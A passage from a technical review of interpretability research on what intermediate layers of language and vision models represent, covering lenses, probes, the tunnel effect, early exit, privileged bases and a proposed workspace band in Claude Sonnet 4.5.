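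*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The switch from erasing to strengthening came at a broadly similar relative depth in models of every size, and neither reasoning training nor contest mathematics consistently moved it deeper. But the start of refinement differed under other measures. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter base model on everyday sentence completion:

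| Sign that refinement has begun | Depth |
|---|---|
| Updates start to strengthen the state | 69% |
| Logit lens's divergence from the output falls below half its maximum | 95% |
| Logit lens's top five tokens overlap with the output's by more than 30% | 97% |

In about a quarter of the network, then, the updates strengthen something that the logit lens does not decode as the eventual answer. This may be content that isn't yet a prediction, or a prediction in a form that the logit lens cannot decode. Hu and colleagues concede that their measures are somewhat unstable. In one small reasoning model, the divergence criterion placed the transition at layer 20 for sentence completion and at layer 1 for school mathematics.

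### Frequent words as first guesses

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the early readings by cutting off Wikipedia passages at random points and following the tuned lens's top token through the layers of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At Pythia's first layer, more than 75 percent of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in Wikipedia, such as "the", compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80 percent of these early guesses had changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top token was outside the hundred most frequent, it changed almost every time.

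Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". With little context available, the model's early predictions favor common words, and later layers refine those predictions. However, they measure refinement as the share of early top tokens that differ from the final one, and replacement would also make that share high. A top token can change because the estimate improved gradually until another word overtook it, or because a later layer produced the answer without building on the earlier estimate.

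The pattern might also come from the lens. It vanishes with the logit lens, whose early top tokens are mostly rare ones. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failure in early layers and to the sheer number of rare tokens. But the tuned lens has a default of its own. If a state contained no information about the next token, the lens would minimise its training error by giving the model's average prediction,

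$$\bar{p} = \mathbb{E}[p_{\mathrm{final}}]$$

for every text. The top token would then always be the same very common one. A lens that reads "the" may therefore have found a guess in the state, or it may have found almost nothing.

To check for bias, Gupta and colleagues compared the lens's average probability for each token with the final layer's and found a close match. This doesn't separate the two explanations, because training pushes the lens towards that match even when the state is uninformative. They also argue that a biased lens would favour common words at every layer, whereas this one does so only in the early layers. But a lens that defaults to common words when the state is uninformative would also favour them less in later layers, where the states are more informative.

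Their strongest check was to retrain the lens while cutting the influence of "the" on its training by a factor of 1,000. A lens that had simply overlearned the word should then have stopped ranking it so highly, but "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. Even so, a constant vector that raises the scores of common words as a group could also raise "the". In early layers of Claude, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from such a constant. A more direct test would be to give the lens a layer's average state, or states from unrelated texts. If its top token were still "the", the guess would be the lens's default.

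Another experiment, by Gupta and colleagues, doesn't depend on a lens. They took the state at the answer position of a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and patched it into the same layer of a question with the options A to D. When they patched an early layer of Pythia, the model still answered with a letter, because the layers above could replace the patched content with what attention brought in from the rest of the prompt. When they patched a layer after a certain point, the patched content persisted to the output, and the model answered "positive" or "negative".

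In three of the four models, the layer where the valid options first filled the tuned lens's top ranks predicted the location of this switch well. The prediction failed in Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked among the top tokens for sentiment questions.

### English in the middle layers

Multilingual models are a harder case. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2 on non-English prompts with a single correct next token. In the middle layers, the English version of the correct word was more probable than the version in the required language, which became more probable only near the end. They describe the representations as moving from an input space through a concept space to an output space.

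The change from an English word to a Chinese one looks like replacement rather than refinement, and the model may in fact find the English word and then translate it. Or it may hold a concept that belongs to no particular language but lies closer to the English tokens. Let $c$, $e$ and $z$ be perpendicular unit vectors for the concept of a flower, for English and for Chinese. Suppose the unembedding's row for "flower" is $c + e$ and its row for the Chinese word is $c + z$. A middle state of $10c + 2e$ scores 12 for "flower" and 10 for the Chinese word. After the softmax, "flower" is $\exp(2) \approx 7.4$ times as probable, although most of the state is neutral between the languages. If a later layer adds $5z$, the Chinese word scores 15 and becomes the top reading, though the network has discarded nothing.

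The lens itself may also favour English, because of the bias from longer token vectors that Nanda warned of for the J-lens. The tuned lens can't be used to check this, since it tends to skip ahead to the final output and would show the output language early.

Interventions provide better evidence. Swaps on multilingual questions worked in Claude and, in Nanda's replication, in Qwen 3.6 27B, so in those cases the J-lens was reading something that later layers use. This makes a pure reading error unlikely, but it doesn't show that the model translates from English, because a swap along the vector for "flower" would also move the neutral part, $c$. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" left Claude writing in Spanish, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the swap exchanged the name of the language and not the concepts in the text.

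### Accurate readings that later layers overturn

If later layers refine an earlier reading, readings should become more accurate with depth. Halawi and colleagues found an exception in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They gave language models a series of solved examples before each question, and in some prompts the answers in the examples were wrong. In early layers, the readings were about as accurate after wrong examples as after correct ones. Beyond a critical layer, the two accuracies diverged, and accuracy after wrong examples fell. Late attention heads that copied the wrong answers caused part of this drop, and disabling those heads made the drop smaller.

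Whether this counts against refinement depends on what the layers are estimating. A language model learns to predict text, and after a run of wrong labels, another wrong label is a likely continuation. The later layers may therefore have improved the prediction while making the answer less accurate. The earlier reading may also survive being overturned, because a late layer can reverse the lead by adding to one side without erasing the other, as in the four-layer example. Training a probe for the correct answer on the layers above the critical one could test whether that answer is still represented there.

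An early reading can also be right by accident. In the sentiment questions that Gupta and colleagues studied, the lens's readings in Pythia favoured "positive" on average until the last layer. A lens that always gave "positive" would be correct for every favourable review, regardless of the review's content. The accuracy of early readings should therefore be compared with the accuracy of always giving the lens's default answer, just as a probe's accuracy should be compared with that of always predicting the most common label.

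Late layers can also do harm in settings without false examples. Lad and colleagues cite earlier work in which models switched from the correct token to a wrong one in the final layers, and pruning or simplifying late layers improved performance. They also observed that the logit lens's distribution became less certain in the last layers of some Pythia models, which suggests these layers can tone down an overconfident prediction.

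### Models that repeat their layers

Some models apply the same layers again and again. With $t$ counting the repetitions, the rule is

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + f(h_t)$$

where $f$ never changes. This design seems made for refinement, since each pass could improve the estimate until $f(h_t)$ is close to zero. It also favours a shared code, because the same weights read the state on every pass.

Neither outcome is guaranteed. Suppose each pass rotates the state by 90 degrees, and the unembedding has the row $(1, 0)$ for "France" and $(0, 1)$ for "Paris". A state that starts at $(1, 0)$ reads as "France", then as "Paris" at $(0, 1)$, and then as neither at $(-1, 0)$. Each pass applies the same operation, but a reader has to know how many passes have run to interpret the state.

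Sun and colleagues looped layers in models that had not been trained for looping. When they ran a group of middle layers in parallel and averaged the outputs, feeding the average back through the group helped, and the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the group. A chain of dependent steps would produce this result, because layers run in parallel can't use one another's output until the next pass, so each further pass moves the content one step along the chain. But repeating layers two or three times in an otherwise normal Llama 2 7B never beat the original model.

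Csordás and colleagues briefly tested MoEUT, a 244-million-parameter transformer trained with shared layers, on generated mathematics problems. They replaced a token's state with an average one at successive layers to find the layer after which the answer no longer depended on it. In the four problems they examined, MoEUT used more of its depth than an ordinary transformer, and the depth it used varied more with the input. Ordinary transformers trained from scratch on the same problems also used more depth for later steps of a calculation, so sharing layers is not the only cause.

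On multiplications and divisions longer than those in training, MoEUT was more accurate than the ordinary transformer only when the models had learned to predict just the answers. In that case MoEUT solved 63 percent and the ordinary transformer 48 percent. When the models had also learned to predict the questions, MoEUT solved 36 percent and the ordinary transformer 41 percent. The erasure test shows how long MoEUT depends on the content of a state, but not whether that content stays readable along the same directions from one pass to the next.

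### Stopping early

Early exit saves computation by stopping the model at an intermediate layer and using the reading there as its output. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens on unmodified networks to test how often this output would match the full model's. At layer 10, the reading was almost twice as likely to match the final token for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. On average, words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5, and content words closer to layer 20.

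Later parts of a name also became readable in earlier layers. When Pythia correctly recalled a three-token answer, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. After "New York", for example, "City" is easy to predict. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more depth for harder predictions. The apparent conflict with Csordás and colleagues arises because the two groups measured different things. Gupta and colleagues recorded the layer at which a lens trained on the output could predict the next token, while Csordás and colleagues measured which layers affect later computation. A token can be predictable at layer 5 even though the layers above still change the state.

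Gupta and colleagues knew the final token when they calculated these match rates. A working system has to decide when to stop without running the rest of the network, and an early reading can give a high probability to the wrong token. The system also needs usable readings, which in early layers usually require at least a trained lens.

Other systems train the network itself. LayerSkip (Elhoushi and colleagues, 2024) randomly drops layers during training, more often the later ones, and trains intermediate layers to predict through the model's usual output step. The model can then draft tokens with its early layers and use the remaining layers to check and correct them. Because this training changes the intermediate states, its success is evidence that early layers can learn to hold a usable draft, but it doesn't show that they held one before. The tuned-lens results are more informative about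 what early layers hold without such training, because that method trains only the reader and leaves the network unchanged.

Training can't compensate for the loss of too many layers. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on science questions after removing some of its middle layers. Fine-tuning improved performance when less than 30 percent of the layers were missing and made it worse when more were.

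Stopping early at one token can also affect later tokens, because their attention in the upper layers normally uses states from that position, which the model never computed. The skipping experiments in Llama 3.1 70B suggest that this loss is often tolerable beyond the middle of the network, where removing a layer at earlier tokens barely changed the computation at later ones. However, Csordás and colleagues removed only one layer at a time, whereas an early exit removes all the remaining layers.

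## Intermediate layers in vision networks

A lens can translate a language model's intermediate state into words because the model outputs scores for tens of thousands of tokens. Most image networks have no such vocabulary. Classifiers have only a fixed list of labels, and other image models output an embedding, a vector that summarises the picture for comparison with other pictures or captions. If a photograph shows a brown dog to the left of a bowl, a classifier outputs only "dog". A middle layer may also represent the bowl and the dog's colour and distance from the camera, but the label can't convey these details.

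Researchers can train probes on a middle layer, as Alain and Bengio did with ResNet-50. They can also multiply the layer's state by the classifier's final weights, which works like a logit lens with labels instead of words. Or they can freeze the network and train a model on the layer's states to test how useful they are for another task, such as estimating distances. This model is also a probe, but it may have several layers of its own, so its score depends on its own computation as well as on the states.

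### Early and late layers in two designs

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used CKA to compare all pairs of layers in vision transformers and in residual convolutional networks (ResNets). Early and late layers were much more alike in the transformers than in the ResNets, where they differed clearly and the layers fell into separate stages. The lower half of 60 ResNet layers resembled only about the lowest quarter of the transformer's layers.

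One reason is that an attention head can reach any patch from the first layer on, whereas early convolutional filters cover only neighbouring pixels. Raghu and colleagues measured how far each head reached and found both short-range and long-range heads in the lowest layers, but only long-range heads in the highest. The outputs of the short-range heads were the most similar to early ResNet layers. Large transformers trained on less data did not develop short-range heads and performed much worse, which suggests that early local processing is useful even when the design doesn't impose it.

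The other reason for the high CKA scores is the residual connection. The state it passes on, relative to the layer's update, was much larger in transformers than in ResNets. When Raghu and colleagues trained transformers without the connection at one block, the layers before that block had little similarity to the layers after it, and performance fell by 4 percent for middle blocks. As in language models, high similarity doesn't mean that the late layers do nothing.

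The information in late patches also depends on which positions the network uses to compute its label. Many vision transformers have an extra position, the class token, and compute the label from its final state alone. In these models, patches in the last block still resembled the part of the picture at their own location, and probes on single patches predicted the picture's category poorly. In transformers trained to average all patches instead, the late patches were less tied to their location, and a probe on one patch could predict the category about as well as a probe on all of them.

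### The best layer for another task

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 50-layer vision transformer to match pictures with captions. This contrastive training makes the embedding of a picture more similar to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. They then froze the network and tested its layers on tasks it had not been trained for. The table compares the network with three other frozen models: CLIP, which was also trained to match pictures with captions, AIMv2, which was trained to generate captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on pictures alone. Tracking means following objects through a video, and segmentation means labelling every pixel. Higher scores are better for both, but the depth column gives the error in estimated distances, so lower is better.

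| Model (layers) | Tracking, best layer | Tracking, last | Segmentation, best layer | Segmentation, last | Depth error, best layer | Depth error, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L (24) | 39.4 at 17 | 37.1 | 39.4 at 19 | 38.3 | 0.366 at 19 | 0.397 |
| AIMv2-3B (24) | 54.7 at 13 | 29.3 | 41.6 at 20 | 31.9 | 0.311 at 16 | 0.326 |
| DINOv2-g (40) | 58.5 at 40 | 58.5 | 48.7 at 37 | 48.4 | 0.279 at 27 | 0.290 |
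| Perception Encoder (50) | 56.8 at 32 | 42.8 | 41.5 at 44 | 38.6 | 0.249 at 39 | 0.309 |

At layer 39, Perception Encoder estimated depth better than any layer of the other three models, but its last layer did worse than DINOv2. Its best layer varied by task, with tracking peaking at layer 32, depth at 39 and segmentation at 44. When Bolya and colleagues attached a language model and trained it to answer questions about pictures, layer 47 gave the best average score. The last layer scored much lower than layer 47 on questions about text in documents and charts (56.6 versus 65.9), but slightly higher on writing captions (116.7 versus 115.7), which is close to what the encoder had learned to do.

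The attention maps suggest why tracking declined in later layers. Up to layer 32, patches attended mainly to their surroundings. From layer 33, a few background patches became "global tokens", to which every other patch attended. The tracking test matched similar patches between frames without a trained reader, so it depended on each patch describing its own location. Tasks with a trained reader could use the global information and peaked later. This explanation rests on the global tokens appearing at the same depth as the decline in tracking. Repeating the tracking test with the global tokens suppressed would check it more directly.

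Other work on spatial content also favours middle layers. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) recommends layers 5 and 6 of a vision transformer for structure such as edges, and layers 7 and 8 for spatial layout, rather than the final layer. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes to separate objects from their background and found that intermediate layers worked best in most models. Probes on early layers beat chance on natural pictures but performed at about chance on artificial shapes, so they had probably relied on something that merely accompanies objects in photographs.

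### The tunnel effect

In some image classifiers, the late layers hardly improve performance on the network's own task and lose information that would be useful for other tasks. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on small photographs and attached a linear probe to every layer. In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on the ten categories of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the probe at layer 7 reached 95 percent of the final accuracy. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

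Inside the tunnel, the states occupied fewer and fewer directions, until the number of directions was close to the number of categories. In the extreme case, all pictures of a category share one state. Ten categories then give ten points, which span at most nine dimensions, and no probe can distinguish two breeds of dog within the same category. Consistent with this loss of detail, probes for ten categories from another dataset usually did best at the last layer before the tunnel and worse in later layers.

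The tunnel's length depended on both the network and the task. In simple networks without convolutions, adding layers lengthened only the tunnel. In ResNet-34, the tunnel began at layer 20 when the task had ten categories and at layer 29 when it had a hundred. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, performance fell significantly, even though those weights had changed little during training.

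Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how general the effect is. For each new dataset they computed

$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_{\mathrm{late}}}{a_{\mathrm{best}}}$$

where $a_{\mathrm{best}}$ is the accuracy of a probe at the best layer and $a_{\mathrm{late}}$ its accuracy at the layer just before the output. If the best layer reaches 80 percent and the late one 60, the network retains 75 percent of its performance. Of 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80 percent on average, which Harun and colleagues count as a strong tunnel, and only four retained 95 percent or more.

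Most of these networks were trained on few categories, and many on tiny images. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the retained share from 64 to 78 percent. Spreading a fixed set of 10,000 training images over more categories also weakened the tunnel. In eight widely used networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the tunnel was mostly absent, appearing only weakly in two versions of ResNet-50. The tunnel therefore occurs under some training set-ups but is not a general property of deep networks.

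Harun and colleagues also disagree with the 2023 study about what the tunnel learns. In that study, swapping the tunnels of a network trained on two tasks one after the other did not hurt performance. When Harun and colleagues combined a ResNet-18's early layers from the first task with its late layers from the second, accuracy on the first task fell from 64 to 38 percent, so this network's late layers had learned something specific to each task.

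### Looking inside the last layer

Two papers extend the comparison to newer transformers. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov et al., 2026) attributes the worse performance of deeper vision transformer layers mainly to the difference between the training images and those of the new task. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou et al., 2026) is a larger study that probes 15 vision models on 18 datasets, covering the intermediate results within each layer as well as the residual stream.

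The best probe most often used activations from inside the final layer rather than its output. In 65 percent of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, the best probe used activations inside an MLP, between its two linear steps. The residual stream after a full layer was best in only 6 percent. Always using the last layer's MLP activations recovered 42 percent of the largest possible gain over the last layer's output, while picking the best layer of the residual stream recovered 32 percent. Information that is hard to read from a network's final output may therefore still be readable one step earlier.

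The comparison favours the MLP activations in one respect, because they usually give the probe more numbers to work with than the residual stream does. Odonnat and colleagues also averaged the patches and left out the class token. In models that gather information about the category in that token, this may make the final layer look worse than it is. They chose the best location by its accuracy on the test pictures, so the gain from using it is an upper bound.

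The gain was larger on datasets that were harder for the models, with a rank correlation of 0.87, and smaller for models trained on more data. In a more controlled test, Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean images and tested them on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones. The best layer was closer to the input when the corruption was more severe.

### Why training can remove general content

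Suppose the final state of an animal classifier has two coordinates. The first, $c$, is $+1$ for dogs and $-1$ for cats. The second, $p$, is $+1$ if the animal is on the left and $-1$ if it is on the right, regardless of species. The classifier computes $s = ac + bp$ and answers "dog" if $s$ is positive. The usual training loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-cs}\right)$$

With $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, the loss is 0.13 for every picture. With $b = 1$, the loss is 0.05 when the position shifts the output towards the right answer and 0.31 when it shifts the output towards the wrong one, an average of 0.18. Training therefore favours a classifier whose answer does not depend on position.

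The network can do this and still keep the position by setting $b$ to zero. But normalisation favours removing $p$ as well. Rescaling the state $(1, 1)$ to length 1 reduces the species component to 0.71, while $(1, 0)$ keeps it at 1, so the same weight $a$ gives a more confident answer without $p$. Contrastive training can have a similar effect, because captions seldom give exact positions. Late layers may therefore lose general content, but not necessarily.

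The development of Perception Encoder fits this account. Over a series of changes to the training recipe, the best layer's score for detecting objects rose by almost 10 points, while the last layer's score soon stopped improving. Larger batches and a different optimiser helped the network match images to captions but did not improve its best layer for detection. Bolya and colleagues conclude that the encoder learns general content in its intermediate layers and uses its last layers to construct the embedding.

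If the training objective determines what the last layers keep, changing the objective should change what they keep. Bolya and colleagues trained the encoder further together with a language model, and afterwards its last layer performed better than any other layer in every category of language task. This included locating objects from a description, although the new training data had no examples of that. In a separate experiment, they trained the last layer to reproduce both the original layer 41 and object outlines produced by another model. Its tracking score rose from 42.8 to 61.5. Much of that gain came from the outlines, since layer 41 alone was a poor training target for tracking.

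Further training had the same effect in other models. When Odonnat and colleagues trained a model on a new dataset that differed considerably from its original data, accuracy went from peaking in the middle layers to rising all the way to the output. Further training can also have the opposite effect. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) studied a 36-layer model that processes both pictures and text, and found that distances in the scene were most decodable in the final layers. In a version trained further to produce robot actions, distances were least decodable there, and the average score over the last eight layers fell from 0.744 to 0.578.

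### Prediction depth and early exits

For a classifier's own task, one can ask at which layer its answer settles. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, answer this for each picture separately. At every layer they find the 30 training pictures with the most similar states and take the most common label among them as that layer's reading, $\hat{y}_k$. The prediction depth of a picture $x$ is the first layer from which all readings match the network's final answer:

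$$d(x) = \min\{\, l : \hat{y}_k(x) = \hat{y}_{\mathrm{final}}(x) \text{ for all } k \ge l \,\}$$

If the readings from layer 0 upwards are "cat", "dog", "cat", "cat" and the network answers "cat", the prediction depth is 2. The "cat" at layer 0 doesn't count because the reading at layer 1 is "dog".

Confusing or mislabelled pictures had greater prediction depths, and so did datasets that seem harder to people. The depths also agreed well between networks with different random starting weights. Baldock and colleagues then trained 250 networks on different parts of a dataset. The networks mostly agreed on pictures with a low prediction depth, and these answers were more often right. A low prediction depth is therefore evidence of a stable answer, though the networks could also agree on a wrong label.

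Prediction depth gives the layer from which a nearest-neighbour classifier can predict the network's output, much as a tuned lens can predict a language model's next token. It does not show where the network itself determines its answer. Some images have a depth of 0, which means that the classifier can predict the label from the raw pixels, before the network has computed anything. Later layers may also still change the state, for example by compressing it as in the tunnel.

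*Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018) added classifiers to the middle layers of convolutional networks and found that an early classifier is sometimes right when the final answer is wrong. It called this the destructive effect of "overthinking", and distinguished it from the wasteful effect of continuing to compute after reaching a correct answer. For one network, a VGG-16 with a test accuracy of 59 percent, it trained only the added classifiers and left the original network unchanged, so any correct early answer came from representations the network already had.

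Stopping early would achieve less than you might expect from the number of pictures that at least one early classifier gets right. If six classifiers guessed independently between two labels, at least one would be right for 63 of every 64 pictures on average. A working system also has to choose which classifier to use for each picture. Baldock and colleagues avoided this choice by always reading the same middle layer. They report large improvements in accuracy, but only for pictures that were difficult in a particular way. The 2026 result suggests that an earlier layer can also be the better choice for corrupted pictures.

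A network's design also affects how early it can produce a good answer. *Auto-Compressing Networks* (2025) found that a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet did most of its task learning in the last two or three layers, while a variant with long connections reached its top accuracy after 6 of its 12 layers. An early exit would save little computation in the standard model and about half in the variant.

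### Reading image patches directly

A vision transformer has a state for every patch, so one can also ask what each part of the picture contributes. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) takes the approach of expressing a classifier's states in terms of its classes. In its simplest form, this means applying the final normalisation and class weights $W_{\mathrm{class}}$ to the state of patch $i$ at layer $l$:

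$$s_{l,i} = W_{\mathrm{class}}\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{l,i})$$

Applying the classifier's weights to each patch needs no further training and shows where in the image each label scores highly. But it can only assign labels from the classifier's list. If "bowl" is not on the list, the patches that show a bowl will still score highest for some other label. In a model with a class token, training never applies these weights to the patches, so a patch may represent "dog" along a direction that the weights don't detect.

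A map of this kind doesn't show whether the network uses the information the map shows. Murphy and Brostow's experiments on image classifiers provide some causal evidence. Adding a category's vector to the patches raised the odds of that category, so later layers respond to category directions in the patches. However, those vectors came from the J-lens, so the result doesn't validate readings made with the final weights.

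In vision-language models, the vectors for image patches can be read as words. An image encoder produces these vectors, and a language model processes them in the same sequence as the question's tokens. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the language model's unembedding then gives each patch a score for every word, such as "cat" or "bottle". *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applied this method, the logit lens, to patches that show a plate. The early layers gave nothing informative, but from the middle layers on, the top words included "plate", "white" and "round".

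In these models, the image comes before the question and no position can attend to later ones, so the representations at the image patches cannot depend on what the user asks. "White" can be read from the plate's patches whether the question is about the plate's colour or the number of forks. To use this information, the model has to move it to positions after the image, and reading the patches alone cannot show whether it does.

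The lens can also miss information about objects that the patches hold in late layers. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applied the lens to patches in layers 26 to 28 of one model and found mostly commas and words such as "a" and "in". After it removed a component associated with text in general, the same patches gave "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". The component resembles the constant bias that the tuned lens corrects in language models.

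Another problem with the logit lens is that it uses the unembedding, which serves to predict the next word. *LatentLens* (2026) instead compares the hidden state of each patch with the hidden states of words in real sentences and returns the closest matches. For one patch of an image containing written words, it returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word. The similarity between patches and their closest words typically increased with depth.

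The best causal evidence for image patches in a vision-language model again comes from Murphy and Brostow, whose edits made Qwen3-VL mistake a dog for an elephant. Editing one half of a picture mostly affected the answer for that half, so later layers can use the identity of an object at its location. A separate test would be needed to show whether they also use attributes such as "white", for example by replacing "white" with "blue" at the plate's patches and asking what colour the plate is.

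## What would make one level privileged

In vision networks, the best layer changed with the task, the training objective and the amount of blur in the image, so doing well on one test doesn't make a layer special. For language models, Gurnee and colleagues make the bolder claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a band of middle layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5 serves as a shared store for contents the model can report and reason with. To judge such a claim, we have to separate real differences between levels from differences in how we write down their activations.

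### Coordinates alone privilege nothing

Multiply every state in the residual stream by an invertible matrix $M$, and let each layer undo the multiplication before it computes and repeat it before it writes. Leaving normalisation aside, the new layers and the new unembedding are

$$\tilde{f}_k(\tilde{h}) = M f_k(M^{-1}\tilde{h}), \qquad \tilde{W}_U = W_U M^{-1}$$

If $\tilde{h}_k = M h_k$ holds at one layer, it also holds at the next:

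$$\tilde{h}_{k+1} = M h_k + M f_k(h_k) = M h_{k+1}$$

The final scores are $W_U M^{-1} M h_L = W_U h_L$, so the two networks produce the same scores for every input, even though their states may have no numbers in common. The change can also start at a chosen layer, with an extra multiplication by $M$ just before it.

A reader has to change along with the states. Suppose the state is $(2, 1)$ and the direction for "France" is $w = (1, 0)$, which gives a score of 2. Now let

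$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The state becomes $(3, 2)$, and the old direction gives 3. The correct direction is now $(M^{-1})^{\top} w = (1, -0.5)$, which gives 2 again. J-lens vectors change in the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow conclude that only such products of a direction and a change in the state are intrinsic to the network.

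A criterion for a privileged level therefore has to rest on quantities that stay the same under the change of coordinates. One is the accuracy of the best linear probe, since a probe with weights $W$ becomes an equally accurate one with weights $WM^{-1}$. Another is the number of later components that respond to "France". A level can't be privileged because of the particular numbers it holds or because some content lies along a coordinate axis there, since both can change with the coordinates.

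Shares of variance are a borderline case, because $M$ can change them only in a network without normalisation. Suppose the J-space part of a state has a variance of 1 and the rest has a variance of 9, so the J-space accounts for 10 percent. Without normalisation, $M$ could triple the J-space part, raising its variance to 9 and its share to 50 percent, and the next layer's weights could undo the stretch, so the model would behave the same. With normalisation, the weights can't undo the stretch. Rotations are still possible, but they don't change the shares. Without normalisation, the finding that Claude's J-space explains at most 10 percent of the variance would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

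### Parts of a network that favour certain axes

Some parts of neural networks treat certain directions differently. The clearest example is the nonlinear step inside an MLP, which applies one function to each number separately. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the input by 45 degrees, it becomes $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$. ReLU doesn't change this vector, so rotating it back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The next layer therefore can't undo a rotation made before a ReLU. It can undo only a reordering of the units or a positive rescaling of each one. This makes the units inside an MLP meaningful axes, which researchers call a privileged basis. The residual stream between layers has no such nonlinear step.

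Normalisation restricts the allowed changes but mostly doesn't pick out axes, because dividing a vector by its length treats all directions alike. LayerNorm, a common variant, also subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, which singles out the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and removes the vector's component along it.

The optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training, can also favour particular axes. Adam divides each number in the gradient by a running measure of that number's size. For a gradient of $(3, 1)$, its first step goes along $(1, 1)$. In rotated coordinates the same gradient might be $(\sqrt{10}, 0)$, and the first step then goes along the gradient. Two networks that compute the same function in different coordinates can therefore compute different functions after further training. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023)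 investigated why individual coordinates of the residual stream behave unusually although the architecture gives them no special status. They ruled out LayerNorm and limited numerical precision, and tentatively attributed the behaviour to Adam.

A privileged level is a layer that stands out from the others, which is different from a privileged basis, a set of special axes within one layer's state. Every MLP in a transformer has its own privileged basis, so having one doesn't set a layer apart. A narrow layer that all information must pass through is a privileged level even if any rotation of its state would work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues' claim about Claude involves both directions and depth. They attribute a special role to the J-lens vectors, which come from the vocabulary rather than the coordinates, only within a band of layers.

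### Four criteria for a privileged level

A level could be privileged because a specified kind of reader recovers a specified range of properties better there than at any other level. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of language models on 32 tasks that use a model's states to classify, group or match texts, and found that intermediate layers often did better than the last. No single layer is privileged in this sense if the best layer changes with the task, the reader or the model, or if neighbouring layers do equally well. Perception Encoder has no such privileged layer, because its best layer ranged from 32 to 47 depending on the task.

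A level could also be a bottleneck that later computation must pass through. For whole states this is trivially true at every layer of a transformer, because each layer gets all its input from the row of states below, and all these rows have the same width. The criterion becomes informative only for a narrower part of the state, $s_l$. It then requires that the output $y$ depend on the input $x$ through that part alone:

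$$y = g(s_l(x))$$

The representation $s_l$ is not a bottleneck for a task if two inputs with the same $s_l$ can produce different outputs, or if the model still does the task after an experimenter removes $s_l$. Claude kept writing Spanish when Gurnee and colleagues swapped the language in its J-space, so the J-space is not a bottleneck for writing Spanish. It may be one for two-step questions, because heavy ablation reduced accuracy on them to almost zero.

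A level might also hold a code that many later components read. The lowest layers have more potential readers because more layers follow them, so a fair comparison uses the same number of following layers for each level. It also tests the response to other directions of the same length. If as many later components respond just as strongly to those directions, the code is not special.

Finally, a level could be privileged because it holds the contents the model can report. The model can then name what the level holds when asked, changing the content changes the report, and the model doesn't report contents that are only elsewhere. The claim fails if the model can report the same content equally well from directions outside the level, or if the level holds much that the model can't report.

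In an imagined robot, these criteria can pick out four different levels. The robot's network has no residual stream. Level 1 holds a detailed description of the camera picture, including the background and each object's type, colour and position, and passes it only to level 2. Level 2 compresses the description into eight numbers in a scrambled code. Level 3 unpacks these numbers into separate directions for type, colour and position. Twenty later components, which control the wheels, arms and voice, all read these directions. Level 4 is used only for the voice and receives only the type and position.

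Which level counts as privileged depends on the criterion. Probes do best at level 1, before compression discards the background. Level 2 is the bottleneck. Level 3 has the most readers, but it also holds the colour, which the robot can't report. Only level 4 is limited to what the robot can report.

### The workspace band in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed as an account of consciousness, combines several of these criteria. In this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a limited-capacity store makes a few contents available to all of them, including those that produce speech. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a functional counterpart in language models and take no position on whether the models have experiences.

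Across 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, several measures changed at about 38 percent of the model's depth and again at about 92 percent.

| Measure | Before the band | Within the band | After the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between the J-lens vectors of different layers | Early block | Long middle block | Small late block |
| Model's next token among the top J-lens tokens | Almost never | Slowly more often | Much more often |
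| Peakedness of the readings | Near zero | High | Lower |
| Same top token at nearby positions | About as often as by chance | Much more often | Falls back towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors fill | Small | Large | Larger still |

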